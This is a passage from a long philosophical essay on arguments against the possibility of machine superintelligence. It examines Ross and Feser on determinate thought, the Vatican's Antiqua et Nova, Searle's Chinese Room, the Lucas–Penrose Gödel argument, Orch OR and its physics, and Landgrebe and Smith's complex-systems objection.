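Ross holds that people really do add. Someone who adds 11 and 11 is doing something that, mistakes aside, would give 44 for 22 and 22 and the right sum for any other pair. Deduction needs the same definiteness. The form "if p then q; p; therefore q" is valid because no argument of that form has true premises and a false conclusion. Reasoning that only came close to the form would not guarantee this.

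A materialist could reply that people merely simulate addition too. Ross thinks this is self-defeating, because the materialist can't claim it without thinking of addition rather than some rival function, and that thought is determinate.

Kripke himself concluded from quus that there may be no fact about what anyone means, because nothing in a person's past behaviour, sensations or mental images settles whether that person meant plus or quus. This seems to undermine Ross's first premise. Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, answers that we should not expect sensations or images to settle meaning. Nobody can picture a figure with 1,000 sides clearly enough to distinguish it from one with 1,002, but anyone can understand the difference. Followers of Aristotle class sensations and images as bodily and concepts as the work of the intellect, so they can agree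 with Kripke that images leave meaning open. For the same reason, Feser does not base his argument on consciousness or on the fact that thoughts are about things. A dog's desire is directed at its food, for example, and he regards that desire as wholly material.

Critics have attacked both premises. Wein (2013), in *Purity of form and function*, sees no good reason to accept that logical thinking involves the "pure forms" Ross describes, and complains that Ross hardly explains them. The physicist Robert Oerter argued that Ross treats people and machines inconsistently, which Feser (2013) disputes in *Can machines beg the question*. Oerter's example was Hilda, a woman who can add but who, like a calculator, will give only a finite number of answers in her life. Her answers therefore cannot show that she is adding, and Ross has to rely on people's inner certainty about what they are doing.

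A physicalist can also challenge the second premise. A calculator's circuits carry digits in the same way at every size they can handle, and no part of them checks whether a number has reached 57, so addition is a much simpler description of the mechanism than any rival. The philosopher David Lewis argued that such naturalness helps to fix what people mean, and it might equally fix what machines compute. But Ross requires that the other descriptions be strictly excluded, and the greater simplicity of one does not exclude the rest. The underlying disagreement is about whether anything in nature has to meet so strict a standard, and the argument looks inconclusive on this point.

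If Ross and Feser are right, materialism is false, because people do something that no physical process does. Yet Ross says that a machine "reliably gets the results we do", perhaps more reliably than people. He compares it to a flight simulator, which trains pilots although nobody in it is flying. His argument could hardly set a limit on performance, because it depends on functions that differ only in cases the machine will never reach. An engineer can get correct sums, proofs or designs from a machine that only simulates thought.

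Ross comes closest to identifying a practical limit in a footnote, where he argues that a mind that was only a brain could not understand every theorem of arithmetic, because a brain has a finite number of possible states, say 10^140. He thinks that people can, if "accidents" such as differences in intelligence are ignored. But these accidents determine which theorems a real person can follow, and nobody lives long enough to have anywhere near 10^140 thoughts.

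### The Vatican on human and machine intelligence

Catholic teaching also draws on Aquinas. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note from its departments for doctrine and for culture and education, objects to the assumption that "intelligence" means the same thing in people and machines. In its account, human intelligence is a faculty of the whole person, who is body and soul in a single nature. This faculty works through both "intellect", which grasps a truth directly, and "reason", which reaches one step by step. It also holds that the intellect's capacity to go beyond the material world belongs to the soul, though the soul does not normally know anything without the body.

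In AI, by contrast, "intelligence" is a functional term, and researchers judge a system by whether it gives appropriate responses, regardless of how it produces them. The note calls this standard reductive and says AI has "sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, but not the ability to think."

The argument for superintelligence relies on the standard that the Vatican rejects, so the two sides can disagree about whether a machine thinks while agreeing about what it can do. The note accepts that AI often rivals or surpasses people in the speed and skill with which it produces text and images. It treats AGI and superintelligence, which it says some researchers hope for and others fear, as hypothetical but does not rule them out. It also warns that people may find it harder to keep control of AI systems as they become better at learning independently.

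Other passages in the note sound more like claims about limits on performance. They say that AI is inherently limited by its "logical-mathematical framework", and that it cannot currently replicate moral discernment or form authentic relationships. They also say that no device that works only with data can match what people learn from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset. If machines always gave worse moral advice than wise people do, that would support these claims. But the note's reasons mostly concern what lies behind an answer, such as a living body, a personal history and a heart open to truth. The note states explicitly that AI can simulate an empathetic response but cannot feel empathy.

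The note bases human dignity on creation in the image of God, not on skills or achievements, so a machine that did everything better than people would not threaten that dignity. Pope Leo XIV later devoted an encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, to AI. *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is dated 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on labour and capital. The encyclical's declared subject is safeguarding the human person in the time of AI, which is compatible with any view of how capable machines will become.

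### The Chinese Room and biological naturalism

John Searle accepted that the mind is biological but denied that a program could produce one. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, locked in a room with a book of rules in English. People pass in Chinese symbols, and he uses the rules to choose which symbols to pass back. His answers read like those of a native speaker, but he still understands no Chinese. He is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, so he concludes that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

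Some critics reply that Searle is only one part of the room and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could become the whole system by memorising the rules and doing all the work in his head, and he would still not understand Chinese. Most philosophers agree with him that the room does not understand. In the PhilPapers survey, 67.1% took this view and 17.9% said that it does understand. If these respondents resembled those who answered the question about physicalism, roughly a fifth or more of philosophers are physicalists who think that the room does not understand.

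Searle's argument does not limit what a program can do, because his story assumes that the program's answers are as good as a native speaker's. Nor does the argument depend on the rule book being too complex to write. Searle accepted what he called weak AI, the use of computers to simulate and study thought. He also held that machines can think, because brains are machines that do, and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers as a brain could think too, though it would need more than the right program.

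The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a version of Searle's biological naturalism that is mainly about consciousness. Engineers can run the same program on different hardware, but Seth doubts that anyone can separate what a brain does from what it is made of, since a neuron's activity depends on its chemistry and on the work of keeping itself alive. He also traces conscious experience to the brain's predictions about the state of the body, which help to keep the organism alive. A program has no metabolism and no life to maintain. Seth offers this as a serious alternative to the assumption that computation is enough for consciousness, and does not claim to have proved it.

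He also insists that intelligence and consciousness are different things, and warns against assuming that a machine will become conscious once it is intelligent enough. A highly intelligent machine that feels nothing would fit his view.

Both men compare simulated minds to simulated storms, which make nothing wet. The comparison may hold for consciousness, but it fails for intelligence if intelligence is measured by performance. A simulated chess player, for example, makes real moves and can win a real game.

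Biological naturalism would limit machine performance if consciousness did some job that nothing else could do. Susan Greenfield comes close to saying this. According to Awret, she regards consciousness as crucial for values, understanding and "wisdom". If she is right, a machine without consciousness should show poor judgement. To establish this, Greenfield would have to show that no unconscious process could lead to equally good judgements. Showing that people use consciousness when they judge well is not enough, just as birds' need for feathers is not evidence that aircraft need them.

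### When a non-physical mind would block superintelligence

The argument for superintelligence therefore requires a much weaker assumption than materialism, namely that machines can match whatever anything non-physical contributes to intelligent behaviour. A soul would prevent machine superintelligence only if some intelligent behaviour depended on it, no physical process could produce the same results without it, and nobody could reproduce it or provide a machine with one.

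The second condition is hard to meet. Physically, a soul's influence on the brain would be a series of small changes in when neurons fire. A program might learn these changes if they followed a pattern, and a random number generator would work just as well if they were random. To block machine intelligence, the influence would have to be orderly enough to produce good reasoning, yet impossible for any machine to approximate. Penrose's position is similar, but it relies on new physics instead of a soul.

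Even then, a mechanical substitute is possible in principle. In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that stores sensible replies for every possible conversation of a given length and looks up what to say next. It would converse as well as a person, but for a conversation of any interesting length its table would need more entries than the observable universe has atoms. The blocking view could therefore still be true of every machine anyone could build.

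Alan Turing addressed the last condition in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He considered the objection that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God has given to people but not to animals or machines. Turing rejected all of this but replied in theological terms. He thought the objection restricted God's omnipotence, since God could give an elephant a soul if he saw fit, perhaps with a better brain to serve it, and could do the same for a machine. People who built such a machine would no more usurp God's power to create souls than parents do by having children. Both would be providing "mansions for the souls that He creates".

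This is a good reply to anyone who says a machine could not have a soul. It is weaker against a believer who says God could give machines souls but has chosen not to. It also assumes that a soul lives in a body as a person lives in a house, whereas the Vatican denies that the body is an outer shell around an intangible core. For a follower of Aquinas, a soul is what makes a living body the thing it is, so a computer may be the wrong kind of thing to have one.

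Some observations would support the blocking view, such as brain activity that physical causes could not explain. Researchers might find that, when people reason or choose, certain neurons fire in a pattern that neither their inputs nor random noise can account for. They would first have to rule out unmeasured physical causes. Even then, they would have shown only that something non-physical affects behaviour, and a machine might not need it.

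Brain emulation would provide a better test, though nobody can run it yet. Ross accepts that animal cognition should have a biological explanation, so on his view a soul should make a difference only in people. Suppose emulated mice and monkeys behaved like the originals, while an emulated human brain, just as accurate cell by cell, could see and move but not reason. That would be strong evidence that human reasoning depends on something the emulation left out.

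The remaining evidence is the record of what machines can and cannot do. If machines of very different designs kept failing at something that any ordinary adult can do, however much computing and training they had, the blocking view would gain only a little support, because a missing engineering idea could produce the same failures for decades. The evidence would be stronger if someone who held the view had named the ability in advance, as Descartes did in his *Discourse on the Method* (1637). He predicted that no machine could arrange words to answer sensibly whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest person can. Language models now do this well enough to refute the prediction. An interactive dualist can still believe in the soul, but has to name some other ability that machines will never have.

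## The view that thought is physical but not computable

Roger Penrose argues from mathematical logic that people can do something no computer can, and he proposes a theory of how the brain does it. The theory depends heavily on the argument, since without it there is much less reason to look for such an ability in the brain.

### Gödel's theorem

A formal system consists of axioms, or starting assumptions, and rules for deriving further statements from them. The rules are exact enough for a computer to check any derivation. A system is consistent if nobody can derive both a statement and its denial from it. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system with a modest amount of arithmetic is incomplete, meaning some arithmetical statements can be neither proved nor disproved in it.

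Gödel showed how to construct such a statement. He assigned numbers to statements and proofs, so that claims about what a system F can prove became claims about numbers. He could then write a sentence of arithmetic, usually called G(F), which amounts to "this sentence has no proof in F". If G(F) did have a proof in F, F contains enough arithmetic to confirm that the proof exists, so it would also prove that G(F) has a proof, which contradicts G(F). So if F is consistent, G(F) has no proof in F. This is what G(F) means, so G(F) is true.

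The theorem concerns proof in one particular system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains that people often misread it as a discovery of truths that nobody can ever prove. Anyone can add G(F) to F as a new axiom and prove it trivially, although the enlarged system then has an unprovable sentence of its own. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

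### The argument of Lucas and Penrose

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, concluded from the theorem that minds are not machines. Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a mathematician's reasoning about arithmetic is the work of a machine. A machine has a definite stock of operations and starting assumptions, so some formal system F proves exactly what the mathematician can prove.
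2. If F is consistent and includes arithmetic, there is a true sentence, G(F), that F cannot prove.
3. The mathematician can see that G(F) is true.
4. So the mathematician can do something that F cannot, and is not F.
5. The same reasoning works for any F, so the mathematician is not a machine.

Lucas argues that the obvious response, giving the machine the missing sentence, produces a different machine with its own Gödel sentence. Even a machine with a built-in procedure for adding Gödel sentences endlessly has a further sentence that it cannot prove. He compares the dispute to a game in which the defender of machines first specifies a machine and Lucas then finds a sentence it cannot prove. Alan Turing had already objected in 1950 that such a victory is petty, because some other machine could supply the answer. Lucas replied that he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not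 which are superior, and that one difference is enough to show they are not the same.

The philosopher C. H. Whiteley answered Lucas in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, but if he doesn't assert it, the sentence is true and everyone else can say so. This suggests that people, like machines, cannot consistently assert certain truths, and that being able to assert a truth someone else can't doesn't make an outsider a different kind of thing.

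### Knowing that a system is consistent

Most logicians reject step 3. Gödel proved only that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true. Chalmers points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995) that F can prove this conditional statement too, but F cannot prove that it is consistent. The mathematician can establish more than F only if the mathematician knows that F is consistent, and by assumption F matches everything the mathematician's own brain can do in arithmetic. Nobody has shown that people can know this about a system as complex as themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the objection to Hilary Putnam in 1960 and reports a wide consensus that arguments of this type fail.

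People can recognise that simpler systems are consistent. For example, mathematicians can use the stronger axioms of set theory to prove that the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent, and so can prove the Gödel sentence for arithmetic. But a computer that starts from the axioms of set theory can derive the same result, because it too is working outside the smaller system. To prove the Gödel sentence for F in this way, a person would have to work outside everything that person can prove.

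Past errors by mathematicians also give reason for caution. In 1932 the logician Alonzo Church suggested that Gödel's results would not apply to a system of his own, but two of his students later proved the system inconsistent. Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood found an error in it in 1890.

Lucas replies that an inconsistent system can prove any statement, but people do not believe everything, and they give up a contradiction when they notice it. He therefore regards human inconsistencies as mistakes, like the occasional malfunction of a machine. He adds that people must assume their own consistency to think at all. These are reasonable grounds to believe that human reasoning is mostly reliable, but step 3 requires more. Human reasoning could contain a contradiction so well hidden that nobody has found it, and a machine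 could also assume its own consistency without proof.

Penrose tried to close the gap by arguing that if F captured human reasoning, people could see that its axioms were true and its rules valid, since mathematicians would hardly rely on rules they found dubious. Chalmers answers that F could be a simulation of a whole brain, or an artificial neural network that takes in a statement and eventually outputs "yes" or "no", rather than a list of axioms and rules. Logicians can convert any such system into axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the original system, and nobody could tell by inspecting them whether they were valid.

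The physicist John Collins made a different objection in *On the Compatibility Between Physics and Intelligent Organisms* (2001). Penrose often uses a close relative of Gödel's theorem, Turing's result that no program can correctly decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. Collins observes that this result applies to programs that receive all their input at the start, whereas a working mathematician keeps asking questions. Recording the answers in advance and building them into the program may not solve this problem, because the theorem that the simulated mathematician has to prove is about the program itself. Adding the recording changes the theorem, and the mathematician may then ask different questions. The objection is weaker if the program also simulates the people who answer, because then no recording is needed.

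### Penrose's second argument

*Shadows of the Mind* contains another argument, which Chalmers considers much better and which most reviewers missed. It does not require anyone to inspect F. Suppose a mathematician assumes "I am F". She trusts her own reasoning, so on this assumption F is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. Then F′, which is F together with the statement "I am F", must also be sound. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, and F′ cannot prove it. But under her assumption the mathematician can prove exactly what F′ can, and she has just proved that sentence. This is a contradiction, so she is not F.

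Chalmers thinks the flaw is the premise that she knows her own reasoning is sound. He considers any reasoner, mechanical or not, that can do basic arithmetic, understands its own powers of inference and is certain that it is consistent. Gödel's method produces a sentence that amounts to "I do not believe this sentence". The reasoner can work out that believing the sentence would make it inconsistent. Since it is certain that it is consistent, it concludes that it does not believe the sentence. But that conclusion is equivalent to the sentence itself, so the reasoner now believes the sentence and has contradicted itself. The derivation does not depend on the reasoner being a computer, so Chalmers blames the contradiction on the certainty about consistency.

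Penrose (1996) replied that Chalmers's contradiction comes from letting the reasoner make claims about anything. He restricts its assertions to one type of statement, that a particular computation never stops. "I do not believe this sentence" is not of this type, so the contradiction does not arise. In 2018, the philosopher Peter Koellner found that Penrose's argument needs unrestricted notions of truth and provability, which can produce paradoxes such as "this sentence is false". He also found that the argument fails in a natural formal theory built to handle these notions safely.

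Penrose himself concludes only that people are not identical to any *knowable* formal system. In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf had already pointed out, in response to Lucas, that a person might be a machine without being able to find out which one. Gödel was also more cautious than Lucas. He said in 1951 that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are problems about whole-number equations that nobody could ever solve. He believed the former, but on the philosophical grounds that human reason would be irrational if it asked questions it could not answer.

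### Quantum collapse in microtubules

Known physical laws appear to be computable, so if people do something non-computable, some of the physics involved must be unknown. Penrose looks for this unknown physics in quantum measurement. In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of several states, such as being here and being there. A measurement always finds just one of these states. Many physicists describe this as the superposition collapsing to a random outcome.

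Penrose proposes that superpositions collapse by themselves because of gravity. A mass in two places at once would bend space and time in two ways at once, which he thinks is unstable. The superposition should last for a time of about

τ ≈ ħ / E,

where ħ is a constant of quantum physics, about 10^−34 joule-seconds, and E is the gravitational energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. A superposition of a single electron could last for ages, while that of a cat would end almost immediately. Penrose also conjectures that the outcome is neither random nor computable.

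The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this might happen in the brain's microtubules, protein tubes about 25 nanometres wide that support the cell and serve as tracks for transport inside it. In the 1990s he and Penrose developed a theory called orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR, in which the proteins in many microtubules enter a joint superposition that gravity then collapses. They propose that each collapse is a moment of awareness and that its outcome influences which neurons fire. They link these events to brain rhythms of about 40 cycles a second, which would require a superposition to last about 25 milliseconds.

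*A Note on the Lucas Argument* rightly treats this theory as separate from the argument from Gödel. The brain could use quantum effects even if Lucas was wrong, and if he was right that the mind is not a machine, microtubules might not be the reason.

### The evidence from physics and biology

Contact with surrounding particles easily destroys superpositions, a process called decoherence. In *Importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), the physicist Max Tegmark calculated how long superpositions could last in a brain. He got about 10^−20 seconds for a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing, and about 10^−13 seconds for a superposition in a microtubule. Neural processes relevant to thought take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, at least ten billion times longer.

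Hameroff and the physicists Scott Hagan and Jack Tuszynski replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed a different model, in which the two superposed states are much further apart than in Orch OR. After correcting for this and other differences, they calculated a decoherence time of 10^−5 to 10^−4 seconds. To reach 10^−2 to 10^−1 seconds, long enough for the theory, they had to assume that ordered water and a surrounding protein gel shield the microtubules.

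Both sides calculated these times rather than measuring them. The shielding is the least certain part of the reply, and without it even the longest corrected time is about 250 times too short. Some physicists who are optimistic about quantum effects in microtubules also get shorter times. In *On the potential of microtubules for scalable quantum computation* (2025), Nick Mavromatos, Andreas Mershin and Dimitri Nanopoulos estimated about a millionth of a second.

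Sandro Donadi and colleagues tested the gravitational part of the theory in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse* (2021). Lajos Diósi had independently proposed a collapse rule much like Penrose's. In his version, each collapse gives charged particles a small random kick, which makes them emit faint radiation. The team looked for this radiation with a germanium detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, where the rock blocks most cosmic rays. In about two months they recorded 576 events in the relevant energy range, compared with about 506 expected from known sources. The simplest version of the model predicts a far larger excess. The model remains viable only if each particle's mass is spread over a distance at least ten times larger than the natural value, which makes collapse slower and weaker.

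In 2022 some of the same physicists applied the result to Orch OR and judged the form of the theory based on this simplest model highly implausible. Penrose holds that collapse in his own version produces no such radiation, so the experiment counts strongly against Diósi's version but only indirectly against Penrose's. There is no finished theory of Penrose's version to test.

Supporters find more encouragement in work on anaesthetics, which Hameroff believes switch off consciousness by acting on microtubules. In 2024 Michael Wiest's group at Wellesley College gave rats epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, then exposed them to the anaesthetic isoflurane. The treated rats took on average 69 seconds longer to lose the reflex to turn upright, a large effect by the usual statistical standards. Aarat Kalra and colleagues reported in 2023 that energy from absorbed light travels about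 6.6 nanometres along microtubules in a test tube, further than standard theory predicts, and that two anaesthetics shorten the distance. Nathan Babcock and colleagues found in 2024 that microtubules fluoresce more efficiently than their separate building blocks, which they attribute to a collective quantum effect called superradiance.

The rat experiment suggests that microtubules have some role in anaesthesia, but they do many ordinary jobs in a neuron, and a drug that stabilises them could change the response to isoflurane without any quantum effect. Anaesthetics also have well-established targets outside microtubules. Rachel Jurd and colleagues showed in 2003 that mice with one altered building block in a receptor on the surface of their neurons are much less sensitive to the anaesthetics etomidate and propofol. The light experiments are better evidence for quantum effects, but they involve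 ultraviolet light and the effects last far less than 25 milliseconds.

Even much stronger results of this kind would leave Penrose's main claim unsupported. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, the physicist Stanley Klein complained in 1995 that Penrose never identified a change in the connections between neurons that quantum processes could make and classical ones could not. Finding such a change would show that the brain uses quantum mechanics, which is itself computable. Showing that the brain goes beyond what computers can calculate would require evidence about the pattern of the outcomes. Direct observation could hardly provide that evidence, because some program could print any finite list of outcomes. The case for non-computability would have to come from a well-tested theory of collapse or from an argument such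 as Gödel's.

### Quantum computers and the physical Church–Turing thesis

A quantum computer is built to use superposition. Its basic unit, the qubit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and describing n qubits takes 2^n numbers. An ordinary computer can store those numbers and update them step by step, so it can work out everything the quantum computer would do, given enough time and memory. For 300 qubits it would need about 10^90 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The ordinary computer would need enormously more time and memory, but in principle the two kinds of computer can solve exactly the same problems.

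Quantum computers are known to be much faster than ordinary computers for certain problems, such as factoring large numbers and simulating molecules, but they cannot compute any additional functions. Grabowska and Gunia (2024), in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, trace the contrary belief partly to the idea that a qubit can hold infinitely many values and so infinite information. But a measurement extracts at most one bit from each qubit. The randomness of measurement doesn't extend what can be computed either, since computer scientists proved in 1956 that a computer with a source of random numbers can compute only the functions that an ordinary one can. This is why Penrose needs a new kind of collapse, with outcomes that are not random.

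The physical Church–Turing thesis rules out the view that thought is physical but not computable. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) formulates the thesis in terms of functions, which are rules that give an output for each input. It says that a physical system can calculate a function if and only if a Turing machine can. A physical system can calculate any function a Turing machine can, because anyone with enough pencils and paper can carry out the machine's steps. The converse depends on the claims that quantum mechanics governs everything in the universe, that a quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and that a Turing machine can simulate a quantum computer, though perhaps exponentially more slowly.

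Penrose denies the first of these claims because he thinks quantum mechanics breaks down when gravity becomes important. Citing the thesis against him therefore assumes what he disputes. Physicists have no complete, tested theory that combines quantum mechanics with gravity, so nobody can check whether the laws of such a theory are computable.

No one has proved the conjecture either, and a discovery could refute it. Grabowska and Gunia distinguish a bold form, in which a Turing machine can compute any physical process, from a modest form, in which no physical device can compute a function that a Turing machine cannot. They consider the bold form false as it stands because some processes are random, although a computer can still calculate the probabilities. The modest form has held up well. Theorists have described devices that would violate it, but these use time loops, infinitely precise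 measurements or infinitely many steps in a finite time. Known physics seems to forbid such infinities, and it limits how much information a finite region can hold. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith also doubt that computers can simulate minds, but their reason is the complexity of living systems.

If the brain relied on ordinary quantum effects, the main consequence would be practical. An accurate emulation might need far more computing power than any conventional computer could provide, so engineers might need a quantum computer instead.

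### Building a machine with the same physics

If Penrose is right about both mathematics and microtubules, the brain is still a mechanism, so Chalmers's reply that an artificial system could use the same physics still applies. Human brains would prove that such a mechanism can exist, and there is no obvious reason why only living cells could contain the right structures.

Lucas came close to accepting this. He allowed that a sufficiently complicated artefact might stop being predictable from its parts and begin to have a mind of its own. He would not call it a machine, but would say that people had found a way to create new minds besides having children. Whether such an artefact is called a machine does not affect whether superintelligence is possible.

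If thought depends on physical processes that can't be computed, artificial superintelligence remains possible in devices that use those processes, but it would be harder to reach. Nobody knows the physics involved, so the timetable would depend on a scientific revolution. Such devices might also lack some of the advantages of digital machines. Engineers could manufacture many devices of the same design but might be unable to copy what one had learned to another, because quantum mechanics forbids making an exact copy of an unknown quantum state. How far machines could surpass humans would also be uncertain, since estimates based on digital computing would no longer apply.

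### Mathematical insight after the AI proofs of 2026

In 2026 AI systems running on digital computers solved several famous open problems in mathematics, often with proofs that other programs could check line by line. These results refute the idea that finding a deep proof takes an insight no computer can have. They also weaken Penrose's broader case that computers lack understanding and that this lack shows in their behavior. One of his examples in *Shadows of the Mind* was a chess position in which a wall of pawns kept Black's much stronger army out. The computer Deep Thought, playing White, captured a rook with one of its pawns, which opened the wall and lost the game. An ordinary player could see that White only had to leave the wall alone. After the 2026 results, a defender of Penrose could no longer cite research mathematics as a whole as the area where computers fail in a similar way.

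The AI systems' proofs do not affect the argument from Gödel. Logicians have known since the 1930s that a computer with unlimited time could find every theorem of a given formal system by trying all possible proofs in order of length. The obstacle to finding these theorems by machine was therefore the size of the search, not non-computability, and the AI systems found ways to shorten the search. Lucas conceded in 1961 that machines might one day do better than people "in nearly all respects", and he called the question they could not answer niggling, even trivial. The proofs also do not show that human mathematicians are computers, since brains could reach the same theorems in some other way.

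Choosing new axioms is a better candidate for the kind of ability Penrose describes. Standard set theory cannot answer some questions about sets of real numbers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, and mathematicians have settled them only by assuming that certain extremely large infinite sets exist. Many specialists find these assumptions plausible, but others do not. Neither a machine nor a person restricted to the standard axioms could ever settle such questions. If AI systems began to propose new axioms and give reasons that persuaded specialists, the claim that mathematical judgement needs non-computable physics would have little support left. If they kept failing at this while outperforming everyone at proving theorems, Penrose's view would gain some support, although a lack of suitable training might explain the failure equally well.

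## The view that intelligence is too complex to model or to learn

Penrose thinks the brain does something that no computer can calculate. Other materialists don't claim this, but argue that people could never obtain a program that reproduces human intelligence. The two obvious ways to get one are to work out how intelligence operates and write it down as a mathematical model, or to let a machine learn from examples. These critics argue that both must fail, so they accept the materialism premise but deny buildability.

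### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith call artificial general intelligence mathematically impossible. They argued this at length in a 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, and answered objections in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). They are strict materialists, and they do not say that the brain's behaviour would be uncomputable if someone knew the right equations. They say that nobody can get the equations:

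1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. People can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
3. Computers carry out algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
4. So no computer program can reproduce human intelligence.

In the technical sense used here, a complex system exchanges energy with its surroundings, its parts keep changing one another, and its behaviour depends on context. The set of states it can be in is not fixed either. A mechanical watch is complicated but not complex, because a few equations capture how it behaves. Landgrebe and Smith count all organisms, and nearly everything else in nature, as complex. They think faster computers would not help, because we would still lack a model of the system.

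The second premise is plausible, but a partial model can be good enough. Meteorologists have no complete model of the atmosphere and still forecast tomorrow's rain well. Landgrebe and Smith accept that language models are partial models of this kind and mostly get syntax right. They think intelligence is different because it needs the whole system to work, and they point out that intoxication or illness can impair thought by disrupting only part of the brain. That is evidence that the brain depends on its parts, but not that every intelligent system needs those parts.

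The third premise is ambiguous. Every program implements some mathematical procedure, but that procedure need not model a human being. Chess programs beat every human player without modelling how people choose their moves. To rule out a machine that matches people's results, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that no other procedure could produce those results. They come closest to showing this for conversation. Speakers' intentions and the context keep shifting, so a program fitted to past conversations may not fit the next one. They use the concept of ergodicity to state this worry precisely.

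### Ergodicity

A process is ergodic, with respect to some quantity, if following a single run for long enough gives the same average as looking across all possible runs. If X(t) is the quantity at time t and E[X] is its average across runs, then

lim (T→∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X].

Molecules in an undisturbed bottle of water at a constant temperature behave this way. Over time, each molecule is as likely as any other to be in any given part of the bottle.

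Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins as often as she loses has her wealth multiplied by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds, a loss of about 5% a round. If everyone starts with £100, after 100 rounds the typical player has about 50p, while average wealth is about £13,000 because a few extremely lucky players hold nearly all the money.

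A program trained on examples can fail in a similar way. Training reduces its average error on a sample of past cases, and the usual mathematical guarantee that it will also do well on new cases applies only if they come from the same probability distribution as the sample. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this condition is never met for human intelligence, because people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so the future will always contain things that the training data did not.

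The gamble does little to support this argument, because it is very easy to model. A few lines of code simulate it, and a student can calculate the probability of any outcome. Landgrebe and Smith warn that it does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack such regular patterns. But then those systems are hard to model because they lack patterns, not because they are non-ergodic. Suppose someone picks at random between a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time, and tosses it forever. Across many such runs the average is 50% heads, yet no single run settles at 50%. The process is non-ergodic, but anyone who watches 20 tosses will almost certainly know which coin it is.

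A program may still succeed without a guarantee. What it has learned may hold after the world changes, as arithmetic does, or the program may learn what is new as it runs. For example, in 2020 Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI gave the language model GPT-3 definitions of made-up words, and it used them sensibly in new sentences.

People, too, learn from a limited past and then have to act in a future that differs from it. Landgrebe and Smith agree that people manage this, and define intelligence as the brain's ability to respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation. So at least one physical system, the brain, behaves intelligently in non-ergodic surroundings without a complete mathematical model of them, which means that such surroundings don't make intelligent behaviour impossible.

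The remaining claim is that engineers could not build a second such system without first modeling how it works. Machine learning is evidence against this. Engineers specify a network and a learning procedure, and the trained network can do things that nobody knows how to explain. Landgrebe and Smith reply that such a network is still a model, though an implicit and only partial one. They may be right, but their argument gives no way to calculate how capable a partial model can become.

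### The argument from physics

Supporters of machine intelligence often appeal to two general results. One is that neural networks are universal approximators: a large enough network can come as close as desired to any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem does not show that training will find the right network, that real environments are not bounded in this way, and that there may be no stable function to approximate. They are certainly right about training. The theorem answers the objection that networks cannot represent intelligent behaviour, but leaves open whether they can learn it.

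The other is the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, the physicist David Deutsch's version of the physical Church–Turing thesis, which implies that a computer (perhaps a quantum computer) could simulate the brain. Landgrebe and Smith make three objections:

- The principle is a conjecture about physics, and physicists have only very incomplete models of nature to support it.
- A simulation needs the equations that govern the brain and its exact starting state. That means specifying the quantum state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, along with the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody has such equations or could make the measurements.
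- Even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one path through a non-ergodic process. It would not predict what happens in an open environment.

The objection that the principle is a conjecture is fair but does little for their case, since they do not claim that the brain violates it. The objection about particles is a good reason not to expect an atom-by-atom copy of anyone's brain, but building an intelligent machine does not require one. Warmth, coffee and a night's sleep all change the state of an enormous number of particles in a brain and leave the person about as intelligent as before, so most of that detail cannot matter to intelligence. How much of it does matter is a separate, empirical question about emulation.

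The objection about paths sets a higher standard than human-level intelligence requires. Every person's life is also one path through a non-ergodic process, and nobody can predict where it will lead. A simulated brain that lived one possible life and handled its surprises as well as a person does would have human-level intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith also predict that tests will show machines cannot cope with sequences of tokens that were absent from their training, provided that testers hold back suitable data and keep renewing it. Tokens are the words and word fragments that language models process. As stated, the prediction is false. The AI achievements that Genewein and colleagues list include a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Landgrebe and Smith have doubts about benchmarks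 whose answers leak into the training data, but those doubts don't apply to a problem that nobody had solved before.

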